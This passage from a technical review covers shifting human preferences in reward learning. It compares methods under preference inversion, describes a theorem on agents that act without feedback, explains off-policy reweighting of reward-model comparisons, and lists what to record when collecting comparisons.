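| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When half of the users had inverted preferences, methods that forget everything equally scored 0.544 to 0.560 with sliding windows, 0.581 or 0.614 with discounting, and 0.621 with restarts. Continuing to learn brought the largest single gain, from 0.541 to 0.601. When three-quarters had changed, a model that had stopped learning did worse than random choice.

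These results are weaker evidence for selective forgetting than they appear. The test inverts all of the scores for some users, which changes everything those users care about. It therefore includes no one whose preferences change only in part, such as a user who starts to want longer replies but still values accuracy.

The ten passes also replay the same interactions, whereas each interaction happens only once in a live service. After a single pass, greedy selection led PEARL by 1.3 points when 25% of users had changed, and the two methods were statistically tied at 50%. PEARL was clearly ahead only at 75%, where it led by 4.7 points.

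In a gentler test, 75% of users changed gradually over three passes and then stayed the same. PEARL finished with 0.641, PEARL without step 3 with 0.639, and greedy selection with 0.605. Restoring uncertainty selectively (step 3) therefore added only 0.002, and almost all the benefit came from exploring more for users with large errors.

### Agents that get no feedback on their actions

Both PEARL and ordinary online learning depend on feedback from users after the program has acted. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove a result about what happens without this feedback. They consider an agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) that remembers the user's preferences and can ask a question before acting if it is unsure.

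Liang and colleagues prove that if a user's preferences can switch even once, an agent that never uses feedback after its actions makes errors in proportion to the number of rounds T. For example, an agent that has learned that the user likes Coke will keep bringing Coke after the user switches to Sprite, because it is sure of the answer and does not ask. If the user corrects the agent and it updates its memory after the first error, it makes at most about one error per switch. With one switch halfway through 1,000 rounds, the agent would make 500 errors without this feedback and about one with it.

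Questions before acting solve a different problem, that of preferences the agent has not yet learned. If a fraction q of rounds are ambiguous, and the agent can ask k questions that each narrow the possibilities by a factor of m, the expected number of errors with up to K switches is of order

$$K+\frac{qT}{m^k}$$

This comes to 15.5 for 1,000 rounds (200 of them ambiguous), three switches, and two questions that each narrow the options by a factor of four.

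The result depends on when the agent is allowed to ask. In this model it asks only when it is unsure, so it misses changes in preferences it is confident about. An agent that occasionally asked "Do you still prefer Coke?" would detect these changes too, but it would bother people whose tastes had not changed. The proof also assumes that users correct every mistake and do so accurately. If they correct only some mistakes, or correct the agent wrongly, one error per switch is too optimistic, and the agent has the usual difficulty of telling a slip from a change of mind.

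Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove a similar result for a reward model that stops learning before preferences change. If a fraction of users reverse their preferences, regret grows by at least that fraction times the average loss per interaction. A language model trained only once on stored comparisons has the same problem, however much data developers collected beforehand.

### When the model's replies change

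A reward model can become misleading even when evaluators are perfectly consistent and their preferences never change, because reinforcement learning gradually makes the language model's replies less like the ones people judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why unlimited data on the old replies may not solve this.

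Suppose the utility of a reply depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x². People like longer replies up to 200 words and then lose patience. The reward model can represent only a straight line, and the stored comparisons are all between replies of 50 and 100 words. Their true utilities are 1.75 and 3, so a line with a slope of 2.5 fits these comparisons perfectly.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards longer replies, because the predicted reward keeps rising with length. Between replies of 300 and 400 words, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the longer one 92% of the time, but they actually prefer it 5% of the time. Even with a million more comparisons of short replies, the fitted slope would still be 2.5.

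The problem arises only when the reward model cannot represent the curve and the replies change. If the model could represent the curve and the data covered enough different lengths, the fit would be right everywhere. When no setting of the model is exactly right, the best setting for the old replies generally differs from the best one for the new replies. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

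They correct the reward model without collecting new answers by giving each stored comparison the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\rm new}(a|x)\,\pi_{\rm new}(a'|x)}{\pi_{\rm old}(a|x)\,\pi_{\rm old}(a'|x)}$$

where a and a′ are the two replies. If the new model is four times as likely as the old one to write the first reply and 1.5 times as likely to write the second, the comparison counts six times. With these weights, the fitted reward model approaches the best one for the new replies as data accumulate.

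The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, and weights can become very large because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). Suppose both replies in a comparison have 100 tokens and the new model makes each token 5% more likely. The weight is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000, so a few comparisons could dominate the fit. Raising the weights to a small power makes them more equal (a power of 0.1 would reduce 17,000 to 2.7) but brings back some of the bias.

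Weighting also can't supply missing evidence. In the example, no stored reply is longer than 100 words, so reweighting the replies can't show that people dislike 400-word ones. Language models give every possible reply some probability, which formally satisfies the theorem's condition, but a finite dataset contains very few of the unlikely replies.

Ackermann and colleagues recalculate the reward model only at intervals, because doing so after every update would take too much computation. They report better results than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, but note that the correction does not guarantee convergence to the best policy.

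Collecting new human comparisons of the current model's replies costs more than reweighting old judgements, but it shows both how the reward model performs on new kinds of replies and what evaluators want now. Reweighting corrects only for the change in replies.

### What to record when collecting comparisons

Each of these repairs needs information that a bare list of winners and losers does not contain.

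| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time of each answer | Test for drift and discount old answers |
| A random code for each evaluator, and the instructions they followed | Separate changes within people from changes in who answered |
| The model that wrote each reply, and the reply's probability | Reweight old comparisons for a new model |
| Position of the replies on the screen | Detect a habit of choosing one side |
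| Repeated pairs, after short and long delays | Estimate errors and drift |

Without evaluator codes, a change in the pool of evaluators can look exactly like a change in taste. Suppose one group prefers short replies 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of answers in January and 40% in July, the overall preference for short replies falls from 78% to 54%, although nobody has changed their mind. Discounting old answers would make the model follow the July mix of evaluators. It is better to give each group the weight it should have among the model's users.

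Many well-known datasets don't allow this check. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and UltraFeedback have no persistent user identities. OpenAssistant has them, but its typical user made fewer than five contributions. PRISM is the only public dataset they found that combines identities, stated preferences, numerical scores and several replies to the same prompt.

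Developers can use repeated comparisons to estimate some of the flip rates they would otherwise have to guess in noise correction. Suppose they use Birnbaum's method of short-delay repeats on 1,000 pairs in which one reply is clearly better, and again find 18% reversals. This implies a flip rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8.5% to 11.5%. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, these repeats would make up 1% of the answers. The estimate applies to easy pairs, and difficult pairs may have a different rate.

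A test for drift should have the same evaluators judge another set of repeated pairs months later. Detecting a fall in agreement from 82% to 76% takes about 720 repeats at each delay. This is far too many for one user but practical for a company with a large pool of long-term annotators.

Developers should run such a test before they combine answers from different periods. They can also train one model that weights all answers equally and another that gives older answers less weight, then compare how well each predicts recent answers held out from both. If the equally weighted model predicts at least as well, there is little reason to discount the older answers. If the discounted model does better only on certain topics, the old answers on other topics are probably still worth keeping. For ratings, developers also need reference items to detect scale drift.
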